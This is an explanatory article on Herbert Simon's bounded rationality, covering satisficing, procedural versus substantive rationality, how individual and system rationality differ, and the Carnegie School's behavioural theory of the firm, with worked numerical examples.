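# Herbert Simon's bounded rationality and the difference between individual and system rationality

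## What it means to call a person, a firm or a market rational

Bounded rationality is goal-directed choice by an agent with limited information, computation and time. The term comes from Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist. He objected to economists' models in which a chooser knew every option, foresaw the consequences of each and calculated which was best. Simon thought that no person, company or computer could do this except in very simple problems, and he spent half a century developing an alternative.

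Two questions run through that work and the research that followed it. One is about a single decision-maker: if an agent cannot compute the best choice, what can it mean to call the choice it does make rational? The other is about wholes and parts. A company consists of people and a market consists of buyers and sellers, and we call companies and markets rational or irrational too. Does the verdict on the whole follow from the verdict on its members? "System rationality" is a convenient label for this second question, and not a fixed term of Simon's. It means how far an organisation, market or economy as a whole meets a stated standard, whereas individual rationality belongs to one decision-maker. (Game theorists and auction designers also use "individual rationality" in a narrower sense, for refusing any deal that leaves one worse off.)

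Simon trained as a political scientist and began by studying how administrators make decisions. He later became one of the founders of artificial intelligence, for which he shared computing's Turing Award in 1975, and he won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In *Studies of Decision-Making Lead to Prize in Economics* (1978), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences said he had held professorships in political science, administration, psychology and information sciences, but did not list one in economics.

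### The economist's standard agent

In everyday speech a rational person is a sensible one. Simon (1978), in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, pointed out that economists use the word much more exactly, to mean a maximiser "who will settle for nothing less than the best". To show how far they took this idea, he quoted the economist Gary Becker on a husband who reads in bed only if he values the reading more than the sleep his wife would lose.

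This agent starts with preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. They are transitive if, for example, an agent who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Economists want transitivity because someone who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a little each time to swap water for coffee, then coffee for tea, then tea for water, and would end up with the original drink and less money.

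Most choices have uncertain results, so the agent also gives each possible result a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values that result. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If an agent's utility is simply money, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent accepts. If the chance of losing were two thirds, the bet would be worth 0 and the agent would be indifferent. A second agent, who is short of cash, values the loss at −30 and the gain at 20. For this agent the original bet is worth −5, so the right choice is to refuse. Economists count both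 agents as rational, because their standard of rationality does not restrict what an agent wants.

An agent can count as rational without calculating expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on how gambles combine, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility. The result concerns only the pattern of the choices and leaves out how the agent arrived at them. Many economists regarded this abstraction as a strength, but Simon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saw it as precisely the problem.

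Falling short of this standard is not always foolish. The same encyclopedia entry treats completeness as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality, since a sensible person may well be unable to rank two careers. Researchers also disagree about how often people fall short. Simon thought the evidence that people's choices violate consistency and transitivity was strong. More recent reviewers object that many of the experiments compared choices made at different times, and that changing one's mind between choices is not a contradiction.

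A deeper difficulty is that the theory ignores the effort of computation. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory's modern form, raised this problem himself in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply fully with the theory, because the digit follows from things they already know. This holds even if the calculation takes more effort than the prize is worth, when almost anyone would say it is more sensible to guess. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking, but suspected that any such theory would run into paradox.

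Simon had taken up the problem a decade earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he set out to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it.

### Rational results and rational procedures

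In *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, Barros argues that Simon defined bounded rationality by negation, as the practical impossibility of the economists' ideal, and that "procedural rationality" is a better name for his positive account of rational choice. Simon introduced that term in 1976, and his paper from that year, *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguishes two meanings of "rational", substantive and procedural.

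Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions, however the agent arrived at it. Which behaviour is rational depends only on the agent's goals and the environment.

Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Here one judges the process that produced the choice.

Simon used the example of a shopper who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and a number of calories within set limits, and who has a list of foods with their prices and contents. According to Simon, this problem has exactly one substantively rational answer, and a computer can find it. A shopper who happened on that diet by copying a neighbour's basket would make a substantively rational purchase without any real deliberation. Another shopper might deliberate as carefully as anyone could reasonably ask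 but buy the wrong food because the price list was, through no fault of their own, a week out of date.

Economists usually meant substantive rationality and psychologists procedural rationality, and Simon thought this was why the two professions had so little to say to each other. Economists who assumed a goal and substantive rationality could work out behaviour from the environment alone, so no finding about the human mind could change their conclusions. Simon knew of no American doctoral programme in economics that required its students to read the psychology of choice.

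The second definition doesn't settle what counts as "appropriate". Guessing is appropriate for betting a euro on a digit of π, but not for setting the dose of a drug. Judging a procedure therefore needs its own standard, which must account for the stakes, the time available and the decision-maker's computing power. Simon developed his full case for judging procedures from 1972, and it rests on problems whose best answer no feasible computation can find.

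### Inner and outer environments

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) used a scheme borrowed from engineering to treat individuals, firms and markets in the same way. He used "artificial" without disparagement, to describe a thing that people have made and that has its form because of some purpose.

Whether a thing serves its purpose depends on how well its inner environment suits its outer environment. The inner environment is the thing's parts and how they are organized. The outer environment is the surroundings it has to work in. A sundial tells the time better in Phoenix than in Boston, and not at all in an Arctic winter. A clock for finding longitude at sea has to keep time on a pitching deck, so it needs delicate features that a mantelpiece clock does not.

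When a system fits its environment well, an observer can predict much of its behaviour while knowing almost nothing about how it works inside. Someone who has never studied Arctic animals can guess that many of them are white, and an economist who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how it will change its prices after a new sales tax. The inner workings matter when the task gets hard. Under ordinary traffic a bridge is just a flat surface, and engineers learn how much its materials can bear when it is overloaded. On Simon's account human rationality is similar, because an observer can learn what people want by watching them solve easy problems, and how they think by watching them struggle with hard ones.

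Simon then applied the scheme to individuals, business firms, markets and whole economies. At each level, the outer environment is the behaviour of the other individuals, firms, markets or economies, and the inner environment is the system's own goals and its capacity for adaptive behaviour. Substantive rationality is how well the system adjusts to its outer environment. Procedural rationality is its ability to discover, through knowledge and computation, how to adjust.

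What it means to call a firm rational depends a good deal on where one draws the line between inside and outside. In discussing the textbook firm, Simon drew it at the entrepreneur's skin, so the factory belongs to the outer environment and only the brain, perhaps helped by a computer, is inside. The firm is then one person, and the question of how a rational whole relates to its parts does not arise. If one instead draws the line around the entire company, the inner environment contains hundreds of people with their own goals and limits, and whether together they make a rational firm has to be investigated.

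Markets raise a further difficulty, because it is not obvious that a market has goals. In his 1978 lecture, Simon addressed this by borrowing the social scientists' idea of a functional institution, which is one that reasonable people might create and maintain to meet a social need, even if nobody intended the result. He stressed that calling an institution functional shows only that it is one way to meet the need. It may not be the only way or a good one. For example, societies have fed themselves by hunting, by farming and by plundering their neighbours.

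### Three standards for a system

People who call an organisation or a market rational may be applying any of three standards, and a system can meet one while failing another.

The standard of consistency used for individuals also applies to groups that choose as a unit, such as firms, committees or governments. A board that ranks project A above B and B above C, for example, is consistent if it also ranks A above C. The standard fits markets poorly, since prices and quantities emerge from thousands of separate trades and nobody selects the overall result.

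Attaining goals is a more practical test of rationality, though somebody has to specify the goals. One modest goal for a market is to clear, which means the quantity on offer roughly matches the quantity people buy. Simon, whose usual example was brussels sprouts, noted that clearing requires very little. Prices have to fall when there is a glut, and growers have to plant less when prices fall or unsold stock piles up.

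When economists call a market rational, they usually mean that it is efficient. Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for anything above €20, one buyer would pay up to €100 and another up to €60. The largest possible gain from trade is €80, which is €100 minus €20. If the second buyer gets the bicycle, the gain is only €40, so the market's allocative efficiency is 50%. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. This outcome is not, because the first buyer could offer the second €80 for the bicycle and both would be better off. Neither measure depends on how the gain is divided. Efficiency would have been 100% whether the first buyer had paid the seller €21 or €99.

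A firm or market can be rational in one sense and not in another. A company that ranks every project by how much a relative of the founder likes it may be perfectly consistent and still go bankrupt. A factory that pours smoke over its neighbours without paying them can sell in a market that clears every day, but its price leaves out the harm from the smoke, so the product is too cheap and people buy too much of it. If clean air is worth more to the neighbours than the last few units of output are worth to the factory and its customers, some deal would leave everyone better off, and the market has not produced it. In a famine, a grain market can be fully efficient, realising every available gain from trade as measured by what people are able to pay, but if the goal is to feed the population, it fails because those with no money starve.

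Simon held that markets commonly meet the modest standard and that economists had exaggerated how well they meet the demanding one. The proofs that competitive markets reach a Pareto optimum assume perfect competition and agents who maximise, and he thought real agents don't maximise. He wrote of markets optimising that "they don't", which is a stronger claim than his argument supports. If a proof's assumptions are false, the proof gives no reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion might still hold, or nearly hold, for some other reason.

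### Two rational players and a bad result

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard demonstration that individuals can be rational while the system they form is not. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

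| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so a rational row player doesn't need to guess what the column player will do. The column player has the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

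Three of the four cells are Pareto optimal, including the two in which only one player defects, since any move away from those leaves the defector worse off. The exception is mutual defection, which is where sound individual reasoning leads. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition that the lone defector's payoff must be the highest, followed by the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the numbers only as a ranking. A ranking is enough to show that mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, but to say that the pair has lost two thirds of the available total, getting 2 instead of 6, one must also assume that the two players' payoffs can be added together.

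Bounded rationality does not cause this outcome. Both players know the whole table and reason without error, so a faster computer or more time to think would change nothing. Removing the limits on individuals, even if it were possible, would therefore not by itself make a system rational. Changing the game would help, for example if a court would enforce the players' promises, or if the players cared about each other, which would change the numbers in the table.

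Simon wrote that the prisoner's dilemma has no obvious rational strategy, though by the economists' definition a single round plainly has one. His statement makes more sense as a doubt about that definition. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a similar doubt in the 1980s, when he argued that what it means for an individual to be rational depends partly on the social setting. Whether the system is rational also depends on who is counted as part of it. The result is a failure for the two suspects, but the system works very well for the police, who separated them to get two confessions.

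A system can also do better than its parts. *The Sciences of the Artificial* describes von Neumann's problem of how to build a reliable computer from unreliable components. Once the components are as good as they can be, the engineer can improve only their arrangement. If three components each give the right answer 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and the vote-counter never fails, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If all three always fail on the same occasions, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single component.

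## Simon's model of limited choice, 1947 to 1957

Simon's interest in how individuals make decisions grew out of his work on organisations, the subject of his first major book, *Administrative Behavior* (1947). To explain what an organisation does for its members, he had to work out what they cannot do on their own.

Barros describes three ways Simon thought real administrators fall short of the economists' ideal. They know only fragments of the consequences of their actions. They have to imagine how much they will value results they have not yet experienced. They think of only a few of the possible actions. A town manager choosing a site for a fire station might compare four sites out of hundreds, guess at how traffic will grow, and fail to foresee how much the neighbours will come to hate the siren.

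The limits on this list concern knowledge, and a person with incomplete knowledge can still choose the option that is best as far as they know. The 1947 book recommends doing so, since its "criterion of efficiency" calls for the alternative that gives the largest result for the resources used. In a long introduction to the 1976 edition, Simon read all of his later theory into the list, which Barros calls an anachronism. When a former student, Antonio Maria da Silveira, suggested to Simon in 1991 that the book's theme had been maximisation, Simon agreed.

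The book lacked a limit on computation. Simon added one in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which he first drafted as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published in 1955. The paper uses neither of the terms people now associate with it. As far as Barros knows, Simon first used "satisficing" in print in 1956 and "bounded rationality" in 1957, in his collection *Models of Man*. There he stated the principle that the mind's capacity for solving complex problems is very small compared with the size of the problems it would have to solve to behave rationally in the real world.

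### The 1955 model

Simon started with the same parts as the economists: a set of available actions, the subset of these that the agent considers, a set of possible outcomes, and a payoff function that gives each outcome its utility. Each action leads to one or more outcomes, and the agent may have only a rough idea which.

An agent who maximises expected utility needs all of this, plus a probability for every outcome of every action. A more cautious agent, who picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, needs the payoffs but not the probabilities. Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity, although he allowed that the unconscious mind might be better at them than the conscious mind.

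Simon's main simplification was to the payoff. His agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory ones, with a payoff of 1, and unsatisfactory ones, with a payoff of 0. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level.

One objection is that the model scores $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any sensible owner would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that buyers often come one at a time, so an owner must accept or refuse $16,000 before anyone offers $25,000. He added that if extra money brings less and less extra benefit, a single jump from 0 to 1 may be a tolerable approximation to the true payoffs. Neither reply covers an owner who has both offers at once. Simon had that owner take the higher offer, which is plainly right, but the model gives no reason to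 prefer it because both offers have a payoff of 1.

The simplification can save an enormous amount of computation. Simon thought that a chess player in the middle of a game looks for a position that is clearly won, finds a move that might lead to it, and then checks the opponent's replies. If the opponent has a way out, the player drops that move and tries another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and he estimated that he would need to examine fewer than 100. The method works in games where a good share of the winning positions are easy to recognise, but a player whose only winning line looks unremarkable will probably miss it.

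Simon's agent examines options in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one. Pingle points out in *Boundedly Rational Decision-Making under Certainty and Uncertainty* that this lets the searcher use what they learn from one option to decide where to look next. But the result also depends on the order in which options are examined, which makes behaviour harder to predict. A person selling a house considers buyers in the order they arrive, whereas a chess player has no such fixed order for considering moves. Simon conceded that he had no theory of which moves a player considers first, so he could not predict which of two winning moves the player would choose.

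The model also needs no common scale for different goals. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige sets a separate aspiration level for each and takes a job that meets them all. On the economists' account, that person would have to know how much salary a better climate is worth. The drawback of Simon's method is that the person will turn down an otherwise superb job that falls just short on climate. Simon handled groups in the same way, treating an option as satisfactory if it gives every member an acceptable payoff.

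The German economist Reinhard Selten later built on this idea with a theory in which the agent raises or lowers the level for each goal depending on which options are feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a mixed method in machine learning, in which an engineer might choose the most accurate classifier among those whose false-positive rate and running time stay within set limits.

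The model so far does not ensure that a satisfactory option exists. Simon therefore let the aspiration level rise when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it does not. An agent can also respond to failure by considering more actions, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it did this instead of lowering its standards. He gave students and friends a problem about a hot-dog stand in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were very reluctant to stick to the options he allowed them and tried to invent safer ones.

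Simon described the rule for moving aspirations as "a vague principle". He did not say how fast they should move, which makes the model hard to refute. He based his simplifications on what he called "casual empiricism", but later researchers have measured search more carefully. In *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016) analysed the choices of 198 people who each faced 12 problems. In each problem, they chose 100 times between a safe and a risky option and saw the payoff after every choice. 63% of people switched between options more often when the payoffs were losses than when they were gains, and 35% did the opposite. Simon's model would predict this if people treat breaking even as their aspiration level and search when they fall below it. But it would also happen if losses make people pay more attention, so the result only weakly supports the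 model.

### Selling a house with and without the odds

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon asked how the owner should set an acceptance price if she knows the odds. He concluded that each day she should accept any offer above what she can expect to get by waiting. If she must sell by a certain day, she can find the right prices by working backwards from that day.

Suppose one offer arrives each day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. On the last day the owner takes whatever offer comes, which is 50 on average. The day before, she should therefore accept anything above 50. Half the time she gets such an offer, worth 75 on average, and half the time she waits and gets 50 on average, so at the start of that day she can expect 62.5. One day earlier, she should accept anything above 62.5.

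A variant with no last day allows a comparison between this kind of calculation and satisficing. Offers are again uniform between 0 and 100, but each now costs the owner 2 to obtain. She should hold out for a price *r* at which the expected improvement from one more offer equals its cost. The next offer beats *r* with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and by an average of (100 − *r*)/2 when it does. The expected improvement is the product, (100 − *r*)²/200, which equals 2 when *r* is 80.

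An owner who accepts any offer of at least *r* gets (100 + *r*)/2 on average and needs an average of 100/(100 − *r*) offers. The table compares the optimal rule with two fixed aspiration levels and one that falls.

| The owner accepts | Average price | Average number of offers | Average cost | Average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more (optimal) | 90 | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| 60 or more | 80 | 2.5 | 5 | 75 |
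| 95 or more | 97.5 | 20 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 95 or more at first, then 5 less after each refusal | 86.8 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 76.2 |

An owner who sets her standard 20 too low loses only 5, while one who sets it 15 too high loses 22.5, because only one offer in twenty then meets it. The owner in the last row starts with the same excessive standard but lowers it as she goes, so she recovers most of the loss and ends up slightly ahead of the owner who asked for 60 throughout.

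The optimal owner can arrive at 80 only because she knows that offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, whereas a satisficer can apply a standard of 60 without knowing anything about the distribution. But if offers ran only from 0 to 50, an owner who insisted on 60 would never sell, and neither would one who had calculated 80 from the wrong distribution. The owner with the falling standard would waste 20 on her first ten offers, but her standard would then come within range and she would sell. Simon described a similar seller, who starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts "without ever making probability calculations".

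### An organism looking for food

The 1955 paper is mostly about the chooser. Simon had promised a sequel about the environment, and in 1956 he published *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), he described the 1956 paper as a formal model of how an organism could satisfy several needs and survive without superhuman intelligence and computation.

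In the simplest version, the organism needs only food. It lives in an endlessly branching maze with food at a few branch points, and it can see a short way ahead. When it is hungry and sees food, it goes straight to it and eats. If it sees none, it picks a path at random and looks again. Once it has eaten, it rests or wanders until it is hungry again. It has no map or memory and makes no estimate of where food is likely to be.

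The organism's chance of surviving to its next meal depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the proportion of branch points that have food, *d* the number of paths leading on from each, *v* the number of moves ahead the organism can see, and *H* the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Every move brings *d*ᵛ new points into view. The organism has to see food while it still has *v* moves left to reach it, so it can search for *H* − *v* moves, in which it sees *m* = (*H* − *v*) × *d*ᵛ new points. It starves if none of them has food, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, so its probability of surviving is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

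In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, the organism sees three moves ahead, and *H* − *v* is 100. It therefore sees 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 new points before time runs out. The formula gives it about one chance in 22,000 of starving before its next meal, though Simon's rougher arithmetic gave one in 10,000. If the organism can search for a third longer, the risk falls to about one in 600,000. If it can see four moves ahead, each move reveals 10,000 new points and the risk falls almost to zero.

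So an organism with almost no intelligence can do well where food is extremely scarce, provided that it can see many places at each glance. But the risk recurs at every meal. If it ate twice a day and had one chance in 22,000 of starving before each meal, it would have roughly a 3% chance of starving within a year. If food lay at one point in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same organism would starve before its next meal 37% of the time. One therefore cannot judge how good its rule is without describing its environment. This became the starting point for later research on rules of thumb that suit particular environments.

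Simon's formula assumes that seeing further takes no extra energy, so it always helps. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) drops that assumption in a simulation where animals that can detect food from further away also burn more energy. At very short ranges, a small increase in range shortens the animal's life, because it uses more extra energy than it gains from the extra food it finds. Seeing further helps only beyond a critical range.

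An organism that needs both food and water can use much the same rule. It looks for whichever is running low, and as long as its reserves are large enough, it never has to decide how much water a meal is worth. The 1955 paper handled several goals in the same way, and this example adds a reason to think an organism could survive by doing so.

Simon then turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reprints. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of windowless rooms whose doors open in only one direction. A few rooms contain a table laid with food. The doors are glass, so he can see five or six rooms ahead. He spends about three hours a day finding his meals and ten in idleness. One day he finds rye bread on the table, thinks of French bread and walks on. He acquires a taste for olives, and then for particular murals, until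 he spends all his waking time searching. He keeps records, works out which colours of room lead to which foods, and scores each day's meals, but the scores go down.

In terms of the formula, Hugo's pickiness has lowered *p*. If one table in ten has French bread, a man who will eat nothing else can use only a tenth of the food, even though the castle holds as much as before. The story also shows aspirations falling, as Simon predicted in his 1955 paper. Hugo passes four tables, walks on for three hours, and is then so hungry that he eats at a fifth that is no better. He is less particular for several days, but his standards soon rise again, and he collapses from exhaustion before they fall far enough. Changing aspirations are supposed to keep an agent's standards in line with what its environment can provide, but Hugo's change too slowly.

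### The objection that satisficing is optimisation with search costs

In 1961 the economist George Stigler published a theory of how buyers look for a low price. Visiting another shop takes time, and each further visit is likely to save less than the one before, so a rational buyer stops when the expected saving is no longer worth the time. Anyone who accepts this can argue that a person who takes the first good-enough offer is maximising, once the time spent looking is counted, and that Simon had therefore discovered nothing at odds with economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this way of modelling bounded rationality soon became popular in economics and remains common there.

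The house example shows why the objection is attractive. The optimal rule there is itself an aspiration level, since the owner takes the first offer of 80 or more. Someone watching her could not tell whether she had calculated that figure or simply picked it. An aspiration of 60 would not prove that she was failing to optimise either, because 60 would be optimal if each offer cost her 8 instead of 2. Unless observers can measure the cost of search separately, they can make almost any standard look optimal by assuming a suitable cost.

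Unlike Simon's seller, Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many shops to visit. If the owner of the house did the same, and could keep every offer open until the end, her best plan would be to collect six offers and take the highest, which would bring her 73.7 on average after costs. The owner who took the first offer of 60 or more made 75, without knowing anything about the distribution of offers. Later search theorists dropped the fixed number, and their optimal searcher follows the rule that gives 80.

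Simon had answered the general objection in 1955, six years before Stigler's paper appeared. He agreed that if one could measure both payoffs and the cost of finding alternatives in money, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence and call one agent more rational than another for searching longer. But he argued mainly that the agent "does not in general know these costs". To know whether another offer is worth 2, the owner has to know what offers are likely to come, and Simon noted that setting the optimal price requires virtually complete information about the offers in every later period. Without that information, she would have to search for it too, at a cost she also doesn't know, and so on without an obvious end.

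*Embodied Heuristics* and *Mind, rationality, and cognition* both defend Simon on this point. Both argue that he was writing about situations in which nobody can work out the optimum, and that describing satisficing as the solution to an optimisation problem therefore assumes away the difficulty he wanted to study.

An economist can reply that a theory need not describe how people think, as long as they behave as if they had done the calculations. Biologists make a similar case for animals. Nonacs and Dill's *Is satisficing an alternative to optimal foraging theory?* responds to a fellow biologist who had proposed satisficing as a rival to the theory that animals forage optimally. It argues that satisficing is not an alternative, and that the optimal approach already generates many competing, testable hypotheses. This is a fair challenge to the 1955 model, which is less useful to a field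 biologist as long as nobody specifies where an animal's aspiration level starts or how fast it changes.

The two theories make different predictions when the world changes without the agent's knowledge. Suppose the range of offers for the house drops overnight from 0–100 to 0–50. A searcher who knows the new range should immediately lower her minimum price from 80 to about 36. A satisficer will keep refusing offers for a while and lower hers gradually. A defender of optimal search can explain the delay by adding that the owner has to learn the new range from the offers she sees. But she then needs a probability for every possible range and has to revise them all after each offer, which is harder than the calculation Simon already doubted she could do.

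## Whether an organisation can be rational, 1947 to 2011

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that people reach a high degree of rationality only with the kind of support an organisation provides: "the rational individual is, and must be, an organized and institutionalized individual". The owner selling her house decides alone, with whatever she happens to know. An estate agent pricing the same house has a file of recent sales, a commission already fixed by a manager, and an office rule about when to cut the price. Whether the organisation itself chooses rationally is a separate question, and much of the later research gave reasons to doubt that it does.

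### How an organisation supplies premises

Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises. Some premises are factual ("this house has damp") and others state a goal ("the agency wants quick sales"). An organisation gives its members some of the premises and leaves them to find the rest, so a superior can shape a decision without making it.

Division of work gives each member of an organisation a smaller problem. Routines settle a class of problems in advance, so a clerk handling a refund only has to decide whether it fits the rule. Simon defined authority as a relationship in which a subordinate acts on a superior's premise without examining its merits, as long as the order falls within the range the subordinate is prepared to accept. In 1951 he used that range to explain why firms employ people instead of buying each task separately. An employer who can't yet tell which tasks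 will need doing pays a wage for the right to choose later, and the worker agrees if none of the likely tasks is much worse than the others.

Communication brings the premises together. Simon compared an organisation's decision to running a large computer program, in which each subroutine does its own job with local information and nobody needs to be expert in the whole. But specialists usually pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it, which Simon and the political scientist James March called "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). A credit analyst may read forty pages of a customer's accounts, hesitate, and report that the customer is sound. Everyone after that relies on the report, and only the analyst knows how close the call was. This saves the others a lot of reading, but they are unlikely to catch the analyst's mistakes.

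Members also come to identify with their unit. They work for its goals, sacrificing some of their own interests, and the information they receive there shapes how they see the world. DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested whether this narrows people's view in 1958. They gave 23 executives a long description of a steel company and asked them to name its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. If a person's job had no bearing on the answer, a split at least that favourable to the idea would occur about 3% of the time. However, the sample is very small, and in a larger study in 1988 James Walsh found little sign that managers saw only the problems of their own speciality.

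Narrow goals are useful because people can act on them. A warehouse manager can try to keep stockouts below 2% of orders, but can do little with an instruction to maximise the company's profit. But a manager who pursues only the stockout target will fill the warehouse with goods that the finance department has to pay for.

### Firms without a single goal

Some economists set this conflict aside by assuming that everyone in the firm wants the same thing. Ellison (2006), in *Bounded Rationality in Industrial Organization*, describes the standard model of this kind, team theory. Each employee has some of the information the firm needs, and gathering more or passing it on is costly. Because of these costs, the firm generally does best to let people or groups choose parts of the plan independently instead of sending everything to one decision-maker. Ellison points out that this is fully rational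 once the costs are counted. Two departments may act on different information and get in each other's way even though no other arrangement would do better.

March and the economist Richard Cyert dropped the assumption of a shared goal. They worked with Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Augier (2009) recounts in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* that research on limited rationality went on there alongside work on the opposite idea, that people forecast the economy without systematic error. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who bargain over what it will do. The bargaining produces separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, but nobody settles how much of one is worth giving up for another.

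*Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists the theory's four main concepts as the quasi-resolution of conflict, uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organisational learning. Conflict is only partly resolved because each department looks after its own goal, each goal has to reach only an acceptable level, and managers attend to different goals at different times. They may promise the factory long, steady production runs in spring and the sales staff rushed special orders in autumn, without comparing the two promises. In good years the firm can also allow generous budgets and easy deadlines, which Cyert and March called organisational slack. This slack reduces conflict and gives managers something to cut in bad years.

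Uncertainty avoidance means that managers prefer to avoid forecasting, either by reacting to recent results or by tying down suppliers and customers with contracts. They search for new options when they miss a goal, looking close to the symptom and to what they already do, and stop when they find something acceptable. If sales fall, they look first at the sales department, even if the product is at fault.

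This has testable consequences. Ellison reports that in an earlier paper (1956), Cyert and March concluded that firms are most likely to expand sales when profits are low and costs are high. A profit-maximising firm would expand whenever the extra sales were profitable, regardless of the previous year's profits. Cyert and March supported their view of motivation with an experiment in which people aimed darts at the centre of a target and threw more accurately when the target was smaller. Ellison also notes that their analysis of markets was almost entirely informal.

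Cyert and March's account of learning specifies how fast aspirations move, which Simon had left vague in 1955. They made this year's goal a weighted average of last year's goal, last year's result and the results of comparable firms. Suppose a shop aimed to sell 100 coats and sold 80, while similar shops sold 90. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its new goal is 50 + 24 + 18 = 92. The theory does not supply the weights, so a researcher has to estimate them before the formula gives definite predictions.

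Routines change with experience too. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how an organisation uses a routine more after the routine has met a target and less after it has missed one. They also describe a trap in which people keep practising an inferior method because it gives good enough results, and never get enough experience with a better one to find out that it is better.

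Cyert and March turned their theory into a computer simulation of two competing firms. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* calls it arguably the first computational model to give organisational concepts a substantial theoretical framework. Each simulated firm forecasts its rival's behaviour, demand and its own costs, then compares the expected profit with its goal. If the plan falls short, the firm looks for cost savings, then reconsiders its estimate of demand, and finally lowers the goal. A firm that expects to meet its goal never looks for savings, however large they might be.

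### Predicting a department store's prices

The most exact test in the 1963 book concerned one department of a large store. Cyert, March and their colleague C. G. Moore studied how the department's buyer set prices, then wrote the procedure as a program. For a standard item, the program divides the cost by 0.6 and rounds the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. A coat that cost the store $30 would come to $50 and be priced at $49.95. If an item fails to sell, the usual first markdown cuts the price by a third and rounds down to the nearest price ending in 85 cents, which for the coat is $32.85. Other rules cover imports, exclusive items and planned sales.

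The researchers then drew samples of the store's actual prices and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched to the cent.

| Type of price | Predictions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular price | 197 | 188 | 95% |
| Sale price | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Markdown | 159 | 140 | 88% |

Few theories in economics predict individual prices so precisely. The model needs no demand curve and no estimate of what competitors will do, so it is good evidence that the buyer followed simple rules. But it covers one department, and a different store would need its own program. The researchers had also taken the rules from the people whose prices they then predicted.

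The counts also do not show whether the prices were good for the store. If a 1% rise in price always lost 2.5% of sales, dividing the cost by 0.6 would give the price that maximises profit. If customers were less sensitive than that, the store was charging too little. The rule does not require the buyer to find out how sensitive customers are.

### Decisions without a problem to solve

Cyert and March's firm searches because something has gone wrong, but they had noticed that people with a pet project often look for a crisis to attach it to. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen, treats this as the normal case. They were thinking particularly of universities, which they called "organized anarchies". Members of such organisations have unclear preferences, don't really understand how the organisation gets its results, and drift in and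 out of its decisions. Problems, solutions, people and occasions for choosing turn up more or less independently, and the decision depends on which of them happen to meet. For example, a committee convened to appoint a dean may spend its time on parking and on a computer system that one member has wanted for years.

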